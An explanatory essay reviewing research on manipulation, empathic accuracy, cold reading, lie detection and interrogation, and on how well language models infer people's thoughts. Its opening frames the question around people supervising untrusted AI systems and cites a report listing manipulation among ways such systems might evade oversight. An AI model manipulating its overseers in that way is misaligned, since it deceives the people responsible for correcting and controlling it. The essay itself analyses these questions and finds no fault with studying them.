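# How well skilled human manipulators perform against people who know they are being manipulated

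## What do manipulation, mind reading and an aware target mean here?

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, and that the person would object to if they understood it. Con artists, interrogators, hard bargainers, cult recruiters and some advertisers have a reputation for being good at it, but most of the famous stories are about victims who did not know they were being manipulated. How well the same skills work on people who do know is a separate question. A negotiator facing a known bluffer is in that position, and a bank customer on the phone with a supposed fraud officer may be. People who supervise AI systems they do not fully trust are also in that position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes manipulation among the ways such systems might evade oversight if humans began to lose control of them.

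### Manipulation and persuasion

Persuasion is broader than manipulation and covers any change in what someone believes or does that is brought about by communication, fair or unfair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines the terms in much the same way. It treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, and deception as manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it takes options away by force.

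Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It tests them on ten tactics someone might try after failing to persuade another person with reasons, such as exaggerating, making the person feel guilty, nagging, and threatening to sulk. The trickery account explains exaggeration well but has trouble with nagging, while the pressure account explains nagging but has trouble with exaggeration. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two by defining manipulation as deceiving someone or playing on their supposed weakness. This is close to the sense that fits both con artists and interrogators.

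Manipulation does not seem to require an unaware target. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other person wants. These counterexamples seem decisive against the popular "hidden influence" view, which defines manipulation as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Under that definition, nobody could manipulate an aware target, so the success rate would always be zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leans towards this view, since it describes manipulation as influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding". *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) rejects hiddenness as a full definition, partly because that definition invites people to tell potential victims to sharpen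 their detection skills when it might be better to regulate the manipulators.

So a person can know about manipulation and still be its target. Whether the manipulation still works has to be tested, and there is some reason to expect the answer to differ between the two halves of Rudinow's definition. A lie loses most of its effect once the target knows it is a lie, though knowing that someone may lie is much less useful than knowing which statement is false. Guilt or exhaustion can still work on someone who fully understands what is happening.

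Methods that would bypass awareness altogether, such as subliminal advertising and hypnosis, are a large part of the popular idea of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their power "almost certainly wildly exaggerated".

Experiments seldom separate manipulation from other forms of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the people who changed their minds may have encountered both honest arguments and manipulative tactics in the same conversation. Much of the evidence is therefore about persuasion in general, and applying it to manipulation requires some caution.

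### Three skills that people run together

Accounts of master manipulators tend to group at least three skills into a single gift for "reading people": working out what a person is thinking, detecting their lies, and changing what they do.

Psychologists measure mind reading as empathic accuracy, which is how closely one person's guess about another's thoughts matches what that other person reports having thought. Lie detection is narrower and usually means judging whether a particular statement is true or false. Success at changing what someone does is measured separately, by whether the person signs, pays, confesses or votes differently.

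Someone can have any of these skills without the others. A detective may be certain that a suspect is lying and still fail to get the suspect to talk. A poker player may guess correctly that an opponent holds a weak hand and still fail to make the opponent fold. The sender of a mass scam email doesn't read anyone's mind, yet some people pay. Evidence that people are poor at mind reading would therefore rule out manipulation that depends on knowing a particular target's thoughts, but not manipulation that uses a script suited to many people.

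Using manipulative tactics is also different from succeeding with them. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI model used such tactics in conversation and, separately, how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. More frequent use did not consistently predict larger changes. A persuader who knows many tactics may therefore seem formidable without being especially effective.

### Four degrees of awareness

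An aware target is a person who knows or suspects that someone is trying to influence or deceive them. That covers quite different states of mind, and it helps to separate four degrees:

- Unsuspecting: a householder lets in a man wearing a water company jacket, and the thought that he might not be from the water company never comes up.
- Generally wary: a shopper assumes that sales staff exaggerate, but has no special reason to doubt this one.
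- Warned of this attempt: a bank texts its customers that criminals are phoning people today and posing as its fraud team, and an hour later the phone rings.
- An informed opponent who knows the method: a former car salesman shops for a used car and recognises the "let me check with my manager" routine as it begins.

How aware a target is depends on both the person and the situation. The former salesman may be a very hard target at the dealership and an unsuspecting one on a dating site.

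The best-known account of the unsuspecting state is *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. In Levine's view, people believe what others tell them, without considering that it might be a lie, unless something triggers suspicion. Levine considers this mostly good, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar. A related term is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants, which can persist even after people become suspicious. In Levine's first deception experiment, with Steven McCornack in 1990, even participants who had been made highly suspicious remained truth-biased, so general wariness may protect people less than they suppose.

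Wariness about salespeople and advertisers has its own literature. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, complained that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them, and proposed that people build up this knowledge and use it. A review, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, gives the example of advertisements with babies and puppies. A viewer who recognises that the puppy is there to stir emotion sees it differently and may resist. Recognising a tactic makes resistance possible, but people may not always resist. To measure how often they do, researchers usually forewarn people, which means telling them before a message arrives that it is meant to persuade them, or what it will argue.

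A target's awareness also affects the deceiver. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues paired people for interviews, half of them friends and half strangers. The interviewees lied or told the truth, and the researchers made some of the interviewers moderately or highly suspicious. The interviewees noticed the suspicion and changed how they behaved. A suspicious target thus gives the deceiver a chance to adjust. Studies in which people judge liars on video cannot measure this adjustment, because the liars cannot react to the people judging them.

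### How researchers measure success

The simplest measure is success per attempt, meaning the share of targets who did what the persuader wanted. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. A scammer's success rate will be far lower per email sent than per person who wrote back. The measure also has no baseline, so it would count people who gave to charity after a doorstep pitch but would have given anyway.

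A control group provides the missing baseline. It consists of comparable people who did not receive the influence attempt or, in studies of warnings, the warning. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants marked their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with an AI model that had a covert goal, while the control group turned over information cards. Everyone then gave a final answer and faced choices about real commitments, including money.

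Suppose that in such a study the conversation group moves 8 points toward the persuader's side and the control group moves 3. The percentage-point effect is the difference, 5 points. The term also applies to shares of people. If 20% of one group donate and 14% of the other, the effect is 6 percentage points. The size of the effect also depends on what the control group gets instead of a conversation. The cards in the DeepMind studies also favoured one side, so a comparison with them measures what a conversation adds beyond reading one-sided cards. A comparison with people who had read nothing would probably show a larger effect.

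Researchers usually compare studies that use different scales by the standardised effect, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of scores within the groups. If answers in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 5-point effect is a d of 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.2 puts the average person in the influenced group ahead of about 58% of the control group. A d of 0.5 puts that person ahead of about 69%, so the two groups still overlap heavily.

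Lie detection is measured by accuracy relative to chance. When half the statements are lies, a coin toss scores 50%, and Levine reports that people in most experiments do only slightly better. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, which is the share of statements that are lies. A judge who randomly calls 70% of statements true scores 50% if half the statements are lies, but 66% if only a tenth are. In the second case, a judge who believed every statement would score 90%.

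### Why a manipulator's reputation misleads

A fraudster who contacts 5,000 people and succeeds with 1 in 100 has 50 victims. The other 4,950 people hang up, delete the message or say no. A police officer or journalist who meets only the victims meets nobody who resisted, so the fraudster looks irresistible. A second fraudster who is twice as persuasive but contacts only 1,000 people has 20 victims and a lesser reputation.

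The British illusionist Derren Brown demonstrated this effect in *The System*, a television programme first shown on Channel 4 in 2008. A woman named Khadisha received correct anonymous predictions for five horse races in a row, so the predictor's record looked perfect to her. Brown had started with 7,776 people. Before each race he split the remaining people into six groups and gave each group a different horse. Only the group with the winning horse stayed in, which left 1,296 people after the first race, then 216, 36, 6 and finally Khadisha.

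Manipulators also choose their targets, and the best analysis of that choice is economic. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats a fraudster as someone who pays a cost C for each attempt and makes a net gain G from each viable target, meaning a person who will yield a profit. Contacting everybody is profitable only if the viable share of the population is greater than C/(G + C). When 1% are viable, the net gain from each success must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. If the fraudster with 5,000 contacts spends $10 worth of effort on each, the 4,950 failures cost $49,500, and the net gain from the 50 victims must average more than $990 each to make a profit.

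It takes much less effort to pick susceptible targets than to become more persuasive. In one of Herley's worked cases, 10% of people are viable targets, a success pays nine times what a failure costs, and the fraudster can tell a viable target from a non-viable one nine times out of ten. The fraudster then profits most by going after about a quarter of the population. Herley's figures imply that a third of those attempts succeed, compared with 10% if the fraudster picked at random. The absurd story about West African riches lets the fraudster sort people with almost no effort, since sceptics delete the email and the most gullible people reply.

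This is a model, and its account of the Nigerian emails is open to doubt. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, though it grants that such data are hard to get. People rarely record failed attempts. Perhaps the clumsy emails come from beginners who lack the means to do better and mostly fail. The arithmetic of choosing targets holds either way.

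Stage performers also choose their targets. In Brown's *Pushed to the Edge* (2016), three of four unsuspecting people pushed a man off a roof to what they believed was his death. Brown had picked those four at an audition for their conformity. Opponents in a negotiation usually haven't been selected this way, so a manipulator's success rate with chosen targets is weak evidence of how well the same manipulator would do against them.

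Some reputations may rest on events that never took place. A memoir and the film *Catch Me If You Can* made Frank Abagnale famous as a teenager who posed as a pilot, a doctor and a lawyer and cashed more than $2 million in bad cheques while the FBI chased him. WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?* reports that public records found by the science writer Alan Logan show Abagnale mostly in prison during those years. Logan did find smaller, nastier crimes, including the theft of about $1,200 in cheques from a family in Baton Rouge who had taken Abagnale in. The parents trusted him, but their daughter, whom he had followed around the country, did not. Two newspapers had debunked parts of the story in 1978, to little effect. Abagnale replied at the time that the people the reporters had spoken to were too embarrassed to admit being conned, which would make every denial further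 evidence of his skill. He told WHYY that he had not read Logan's book and did not think it worthy of comment.

The remedy is to count everyone who started, including those who left. *Psychological induction into the large-group* did this for recruitment workshops of the Unification Church, a group with a reputation for being alarmingly good at converting people. After the first two days, 71% of the guests dropped out, and 9% eventually joined.

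Counts of this kind exist for several trades, but no single study compares experts and novices against both aware and unaware targets across all of them. The answer has to come from separate research on lie detection, interrogation, bargaining, fraud and persuasion. These fields measure success differently, and a confession rate cannot be converted into a shift on a 100-point belief scale, so any ranking of the trades will be rough. Comparisons within a trade are more reliable, provided that the same approach was tested on people who knew about it and people who did not.

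## How accurately can people read each other's thoughts?

People read each other's thoughts somewhat better than chance, but much less well than they think. Most of the evidence comes from a test of empathic accuracy that the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed in the early 1990s.

### Ickes's test

Researchers record two people talking. Immediately afterwards, in separate rooms, each person watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches the recording again, and it pauses at the moments the other person marked so that they can guess what the other person was thinking. Coders compare each guess with what the other person wrote. In another version, strangers who see only the recording make the guesses, so many people can guess the same person's thoughts.

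Coders typically give a guess 0 points if its content is essentially different from the actual thought, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum possible. In a 2011 interview with Adrian Bye, Ickes put the average at about 20 for two strangers and about 30 for two close friends, and said married couples scored the same as friends or slightly higher. The baseline, which researchers estimate by pairing guesses with the wrong thoughts, was about 5. The best scores were around 60. These are round numbers, and Epley's *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* quotes Ickes as giving 35 for friends and couples.

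A person who guesses at ten thoughts can score 20 by getting two right and missing eight, or by coming vaguely close on four and missing six. The score is therefore not the percentage of thoughts the person read correctly.

The test also misses any thoughts that people forget or leave out because they are embarrassing, and the score doesn't measure whether the guesser could predict what the other person will do. Perhaps the biggest limitation here is that people in these conversations usually have little reason to hide their thoughts. Because a suspicious negotiator has many reasons to do so, 20 is probably too high an estimate for reading a stranger who is on guard.

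Ickes offered two explanations for the ceiling of about 60. One is that people don't say everything they think, so the cues are incomplete. The other, an evolutionary explanation, is that people who were perfectly aware of everyone's needs might give away resources their own children needed. Ickes admitted not knowing how to test the second explanation, and the first seems sufficient.

### Knowing the type and knowing the person

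The baseline matters because a guess about someone's thoughts can be right without any insight into that person. In *Reading Between the Minds* (2012), Lewis, Hodges and colleagues showed 161 students interviews with up to 14 women who had recently had their first child. The students guessed the first four thoughts each woman had reported, and scored 24 on average.

The researchers then scored some of the guesses against the wrong thoughts. These guesses still scored 20 against a different thought from the same woman, and 17 against a thought from a different woman, so only 4 to 8 of the 24 points reflected knowledge of what a particular woman was thinking at a particular moment. Both baselines are much higher than Ickes's 5, presumably because all the women were talking about the same experience. A student who made the same general guess every time, such as "tired, but loves the baby", might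 have scored nearly as well as one who watched closely.

Much of people's accuracy came from stereotypes. Coders rated how typical of a new mother each thought and each guess was. When a woman's thought was typical, the statistical model predicted a score of about 35 for a typical guess and 18 for an unusual one. When her thought was unusual, such as sadness at losing the person she had been before the baby, typical guesses had only a small advantage, with a predicted score of 25 compared with 21 for unusual guesses.

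New mothers are an easy case, since the stereotype of them is friendly and largely true. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Students who relied more on stereotypes were again more accurate. The researchers had predicted that the students' stereotypes would be hostile and wrong, and would make the guesses worse. The stereotypes turned out to be less negative than they had feared, which may explain the result.

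False beliefs about a group can still do harm. Ickes told Bye about research finding that men who had abused their wives tended to assume that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When these men watched a distressed woman describe her marriage to a therapist, they felt contempt for her and were worse than other husbands at guessing her thoughts.

People have the same difficulty judging what others think of them. Epley describes an analysis of experiments in which members of a group predicted how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence and humour. They predicted the group's average rating fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. But they could barely predict which members would rate them higher or lower, with a correlation of only 0.13.

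Knowing what type of person the target is may be enough for a manipulator who works from a script. It is less useful against a target who has unusual priorities or has already guessed which script the manipulator will use.

### Words matter more than body language

Experiments that remove one channel at a time suggest that most of the information about what people are thinking is in their words, rather than in the posture, glances and tiny facial movements that popular accounts of master manipulators emphasize. Hodges and Kezer describe a 1999 experiment by Gesn and Ickes in which people who only heard a recording read thoughts about as accurately as people who heard and saw it. Both groups did better than people who saw the video with the speech muffled beyond recognition. In 2007, Hall and Schmid Mast found that even a transcript alone was more useful than silent video.

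Hodges and Kezer added a finer measure, which was how closely each guess matched what the man was saying aloud at that moment. Students whose guesses stayed closer to the man's words were more accurate. This may sound trivial, but people who suspect deception often do the reverse, and discount the words in favour of body language, on the theory that the body is harder to control. (How well that works for catching lies is a separate question.)

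If people infer each other's thoughts mainly from words, a target can withhold much of that information by saying less. The silent-video results give a rough idea of how much someone could still infer, though the people in those videos were talking freely and weren't trying to control their expressions. A target who says misleading things could be even harder to read, because their words, normally the best cue, would suggest the wrong thoughts.

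### Are some people much better at it?

People vary in skill, but less than the reputation of "people readers" would suggest. Lewis and colleagues found that differences between guessers accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores, while differences between thoughts accounted for 19%. Women did slightly better than men. The standard deviation between guessers was about 7 points. If skill follows a bell curve, someone better than about 98% of the students would have averaged around 38 points, compared with 24 for the typical student, but would still have missed most of what people were thinking.

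Self-assessment is a poor way to identify people who read others accurately. Lewis and colleagues describe self-reported empathy and perspective taking as at best mediocre predictors of accuracy, after researchers spent two decades looking for the traits of a good judge and found few. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to support a chatbot that was describing realistic troubles. The participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it.

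Motivation can make people's guesses somewhat more accurate. Ickes told Bye that men initially scored below women in some experiments, and that paying the men for accuracy closed the gap. Later results on motivation are mixed, and a strong wish to believe something can make guesses less accurate.

Results from students can't establish how well therapists or interrogators would do. Experience alone may not make a large difference, partly because the most promising form of training is feedback, and professional listeners get little of it. In Ickes's research, a single session in which people learned what the target had been thinking raised their accuracy for that target by about 10%. A therapist seldom hears what a client was thinking during an awkward pause. A fraudster learns whether the victim paid, which helps him improve the script, but he learns very little about what the victim was thinking.

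Many people would guess that psychopaths are expert mind readers. When Bye asked about them, Ickes said that researchers disagreed even about what to predict. Some inferred that psychopaths would score highly because they are often so good at manipulating people, while others expected a deficit.

### Imagining another person's view, and asking for it

Advice on influence often includes imagining yourself in the other person's position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether this helps people judge what others are thinking more accurately (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018). They first described some of the tests to 336 people, and 68% predicted that it would help.

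In some experiments, participants identified strangers' emotions from faces, postures or photographs of eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people on video were lying. In others, they predicted which activities a spouse would enjoy, or which films, jokes and artworks would appeal to someone they had just met. Business students played a manager and a senior partner in a performance review, then estimated each other's impressions. Each experiment compared participants who were told to imagine being the other person with a control group who were not.

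Overall, imagining made people slightly less accurate (d = −0.23). The average person in the imagining group was more accurate than only about 41% of the control group. Few of the individual experiments showed a clear drop, and one test of fake smiles went the other way, so the experiments don't show that imagining reliably does harm. They also show no consistent benefit. The instruction to imagine had no reliable effect on confidence either.

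People did follow the instruction. They took longer, reported trying harder, and became less likely to assume that others knew what they themselves knew. The problem seems to be that they replaced their own view with another guess, which was often no better. Similarly, earlier work by Epley and colleagues found that imagining the opponent's position in competitive bargaining led people to overestimate the opponent's selfishness.

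The control groups were also guessing at someone's thoughts, and some of them may have imagined the other person's view without prompting. The experiments therefore test whether making a deliberate extra effort to do so helps. They don't show that people would do just as well if they never considered anyone else's point of view.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes questioning their partner on half or all of the statements.

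| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get nearly 3 right. Without asking, partners who had been together for an average of ten years got about two more than that, and asking added almost four more. Even then, predictors missed more than half, mainly because they had to give the exact number and had heard only a spoken answer. The correlation between predicted and actual answers, a more forgiving measure, rose from 0.50 to 0.81 with asking.

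Predictors who asked about only half the statements became more accurate on that half but not on the rest. Eyal and colleagues chose largely unrelated statements, so in ordinary life one answer would probably reveal somewhat more about others. Still, learning what someone thinks about money may not tell a manipulator what they think about their family.

Predictors who had asked the other person what they thought rated themselves about as confident as those who had only imagined it, which may be why people keep relying on imagination. So a manipulator's certainty about a target is weak evidence that the manipulator is right.

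Asking depends on the other person's cooperation. The partners in this experiment had no obvious reason to lie about whether they would rather stay at home than go to a party, but a house buyer who is asked "What's the most you could pay?" has a strong reason to lie.

### How psychics seem to do better

Psychics and stage mentalists often appear to read people far better than Ickes's strangers did. Some of this is conjuring, as when the performer has secretly seen what a volunteer wrote down, or has looked the volunteer up beforehand, which is called hot reading. Much of the rest is cold reading, in which the performer seems to know a stranger by making likely guesses and paying close attention to the replies.

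Suppose a woman of about sixty visits a medium alone, wearing a wedding ring. The medium claims to sense an older man, a father or perhaps a husband, and some trouble around the chest. Many women of that age have lost one or the other, and heart and lung disease are common causes of death. If the client's face changes at "husband", the medium drops the father. If she says that his name was John, the medium can mention John again ten minutes later, by remarking that he hated fuss. The medium can pass off a wrong guess as a question, or as something the client will understand later. When she describes the session to a friend, she may well say that the medium knew about John, because she has forgotten supplying the name herself.

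Cold readers also rely on the Forer effect, the tendency to accept a vague description as personally accurate. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave each student in a class a profile supposedly based on their own results in a personality test. The profiles were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book. The text said, among other things, that the reader wanted to be liked, tended to be self-critical and had unused abilities. The students rated it as a good description of themselves before they learned that everyone had received the same one.

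Mismatched pairing, the method behind Ickes's baseline, detects this kind of success by testing whether a description fits the wrong person as well as the right one. If it does, the description contains no knowledge of either. A client can check this informally by asking whether the same sentence would also fit their neighbours.

Cold reading should lose most of its effect when the client doesn't cooperate, because the client supplies most of the specific information. If a client sits in silence with a blank expression, the medium has only general statements and whatever age, clothes and jewellery suggest. If a client invents a dead brother, the medium may well pass on a message from him. This prediction comes from how cold reading works. However, vague statements can still feel personal to a silent client who doesn't know about the Forer effect, and silence doesn't protect a client from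 a performer who researched them in advance.

### Language models

Language models work mainly from words, which are also people's best source of information about each other's thoughts, and they have learned a great deal about what different kinds of people tend to think. It would be surprising if they were bad at inferring thoughts, and on several tests they do better than people.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. Items in such tests have a fixed correct answer, so a high score shows that a model knows how emotions usually work, but not that it can tell what a particular person is feeling.

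Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, came closer to that by using real people's accounts of emotional events in their lives. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received only transcripts, while the 127 human participants either read the same transcripts or watched the original videos of the narrators speaking. The models judged the narrators' emotions at least as accurately as the humans did. This is the fairest comparison between models and humans on the same material, but it tested only emotions, and being good at following someone's feelings doesn't necessarily mean being good at guessing their thoughts.

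Some evidence also suggests that models can compete with people who know the target well. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports a study in which widely available models predicted people's personality, daily emotions and key behaviours at least as accurately as those closest to them. Matching those people is easier than it sounds, since ten years together helped the couples in the prediction game very little.

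The nearest thing to Ickes's test is *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. Its 1,058 participants used a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One participant, an inexperienced traveller who was anxious about an upcoming trip, asked for help preparing for it. They found the reply generic but didn't mention this in their next message.

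Three leading models of the time tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. Another model scored their guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 meant minimal overlap with the users' thoughts and 3 meant partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. The models sometimes misread what a user wanted or made up reactions. Stronger models released since then may do better.

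These scores can't be converted to Ickes's scale or used to tell whether a person reading the same conversations would have beaten the models. The task may also be easier in one respect, since someone using a chatbot to plan a trip is mostly thinking about the trip. About 72% of the reactions were approval, so "the user is satisfied" would often have been a decent guess, much like "tired, but loves the baby".

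Jin and colleagues also tested how much knowing someone's thoughts helps to predict what they do next. When the models had only the conversation, their predictions of a user's next message scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real one. When the models also had the user's notes on their own thoughts, the score rose to 30.6. That is a large relative gain, but the models still predicted most of the next message badly.

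## Are professionals better at detecting lies?

Professionals who judge lies by watching and listening do no better than other people, and both groups do only slightly better than chance. Professionals who can ask questions and check the answers do much better, at least in experiments. Lie detection matters to both sides of a manipulation, because the target wants to know whether the manipulator is lying, and a manipulator such as an interrogator or negotiator wants to know which of the target's answers to trust.

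### Judging by watching and listening

The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 206 papers and other reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each assessed 16 statements, half of them lies. The statements typically lasted less than a minute, and the judges had no equipment, no special training and no way to check what they were told. They were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

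Accuracy varied little between experiments. The best group of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven exceeded 60%, and the groups that made thousands of judgments scored close to the average. Bond and DePaulo therefore attribute the occasional report of 70% accuracy mostly to luck.

They also argue that the ability is less trivial than it sounds. Truths seemed more honest to the judges than lies did, with a standardised effect (d) of about 0.4, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, reply that this is the wrong comparison, because a small but reliable difference can be enough to support a psychological theory, but a police officer needs to know whether a particular suspect is lying.

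As with mind reading, words help more than appearance. Judges were right 50.5% of the time when they saw silent video, 53% when they only heard the speaker, and 54% when they had both. Even a written transcript was better than silent video. People around the world believe that liars fidget and avoid eye contact, and silent video gives judges little else to go on. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. An innocent person terrified of a false accusation may therefore look guiltier than a relaxed liar.

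These results may arise because people look for the wrong signs, or because there are hardly any signs to find. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) supports the second explanation by citing earlier meta-analyses that found only minute differences in behaviour between liars and truth tellers. According to Brennen and Magnussen, even an ideal combination of the known cues would be right at most about 70% of the time. They also describe a 2019 simulation suggesting that, with a slight bias in journals towards positive results, the published evidence would look much the same even if none of these cues helped people spot lies. If the signs are this weak, teaching people to watch for better ones can't help much.

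In five experiments, people judged a speaker more truthful when they were talking to the speaker than when they watched the conversation from outside. This favors manipulators, who usually talk to their targets directly. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to imply that the person in front of them is a liar.

### Experience, training and the supposed wizards

Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose jobs exposed them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and customs officials. The best comparison comes from 19 studies in which these professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the two groups were essentially equally accurate (d = −0.025). Across all the studies, professionals were about one percentage point more accurate, but that gap mostly disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the experiments.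 Professionals called 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for everyone else, so their work seems to have made them more suspicious but not more accurate.

Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Neither experience nor confidence predicted accuracy. They added that the experiments might be a poor test, since real investigators often consider whether a story makes sense or conflicts with what someone else has said, and participants rarely had that kind of information.

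Some training makes people worse at detecting lies. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which some observers studied the verbal and nonverbal signs of deception taught in the Reid technique, an American interrogation method. The trained observers were less accurate than untrained ones, but more confident.

Practice can help, but perhaps only with the kind of lie practised. In *Producing deception detection expertise* (Blair, Levine and Vasquez, 2015), 19 graduate students watched six sets of videos over eight weeks. The first five sets showed people saying whether they had cheated on an exam, and the students' accuracy rose from about 69% to 89%. On the sixth set, which was of a different kind, it fell to 46%. The students seem to have learned what exam cheats say rather than how to recognise liars. An experienced customs officer might be good at judging travellers'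 stories but no better than anyone else at judging a business partner's.

A few people might still be exceptional even if the average professional isn't. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman tested more than 12,000 people and identified about 30 "wizards" who scored very highly on more than one test. Other psychologists replied that chance alone would produce scores like these when so many people take such short tests.

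The arithmetic supports the reply. If 12,000 people take a ten-item test and each has a 54% chance of getting each item right, about 240 will get at least nine right. If those 240 then take two more ten-item tests, about 40 will get at least eight right on one or both. So such a procedure could find dozens of wizards even if everyone had the same ability. This doesn't prove that no wizards exist. Ekman and O'Sullivan had earlier found that Secret Service agents scored 64% on one test, better than the other professions they tried. But anyone who claims to have found a wizard should test that person again on many new items.

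"Individual Differences in Judging Deception: Accuracy and Bias" (Bond and DePaulo, 2008) analysed 247 groups of judges to see how much people differ in detecting lies once chance is removed. The standard deviation of true ability was less than one percentage point of lies detected. People differed more in how trusting they were. Some speakers seemed honest whether or not they were lying, and how credible the speaker seemed affected judgments more than anything about the judge. A good liar may therefore have a fairly general advantage that no judge is skilled enough to cancel out, at least when the judge can only watch and listen.

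### When liars are rare

Accuracy of 54% is even less useful outside the laboratory, where usually far fewer than half of statements are lies. Suppose that a security officer interviews 1,000 people, of whom 50 are lying, and judges them as accurately as the average participant in Bond and DePaulo's studies. The officer will flag about 24 of the 50 liars (47%) and about 370 of the 950 honest people (39%), so only about 6% of the people flagged will be lying.

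Since 5% of the whole group were lying, the officer's suspicion raises the probability that someone is lying only from 5% to 6%. The officer's approval also changes it little, lowering it to a little over 4%, because about 26 of the roughly 606 people who pass are liars.

Levine describes overall accuracy as the accuracy for truths times the share of statements that are true, plus the accuracy for lies times the share that are lies. In the example, this gives 60%. A person who believed everyone would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 50 liars.

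Simply being more suspicious is a poor defence for a target who has some reason to be wary, because it also means turning away more honest people. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more of the lies also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

### Asking questions

The best evidence that professionals can do much better comes from *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), in which experts interviewed the possible liars. They used active questioning, which means asking questions chosen to draw out checkable information rather than watching for signs of lying.

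*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a study in which 33 students each took a difficult quiz for cash prizes with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The researcher left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answers, and four students cheated. An expert who trained police and military interrogators then interviewed each student for about four minutes and correctly identified all four cheats and all 29 honest students.

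In a follow-up, five US federal agents, each using their own style, conducted 89 interviews lasting 3 to 18 minutes. The student or the partner had cheated in 40 of them. The agents were right about whether cheating had occurred in 87 cases (97.8%) and about who had done it in 95.5%. Other students who later watched recordings were 79.1% accurate on the first expert's interviews and 93.6% accurate on the agents'.

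The first expert's questions show how this might work. The expert asked the students how they had known the answers they got right. A cheat has to invent an explanation that fits the particular question, while an honest student only has to remember. The expert also asked what the partner would say when questioned. A cheat can't be sure the partner will stay silent, so denial looks risky. Finally, the expert gave cheats an easier way to confess by threatening an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but saying that cheating for the money wouldn't be so bad.

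All four cheats in the original experiment confessed, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of their 40 cheating cases. Nobody falsely confessed. A simple rule, believing everyone who didn't confess, would therefore have been right in all 33 of the original interviews and in 83 (93%) of the agents' 89. The agents' own judgment added only four more correct answers. The students who watched the agents' tapes scored about as well as they would have by following the rule.

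So these experts succeeded mainly by getting people to tell the truth, and much less by seeing through people who kept lying. Getting the truth is arguably the more useful skill, but it makes the 98% figure weak evidence of how the experts would do against someone who has firmly decided not to confess. Only six cheating cases in the follow-up ended without an admission, which is far too few to tell.

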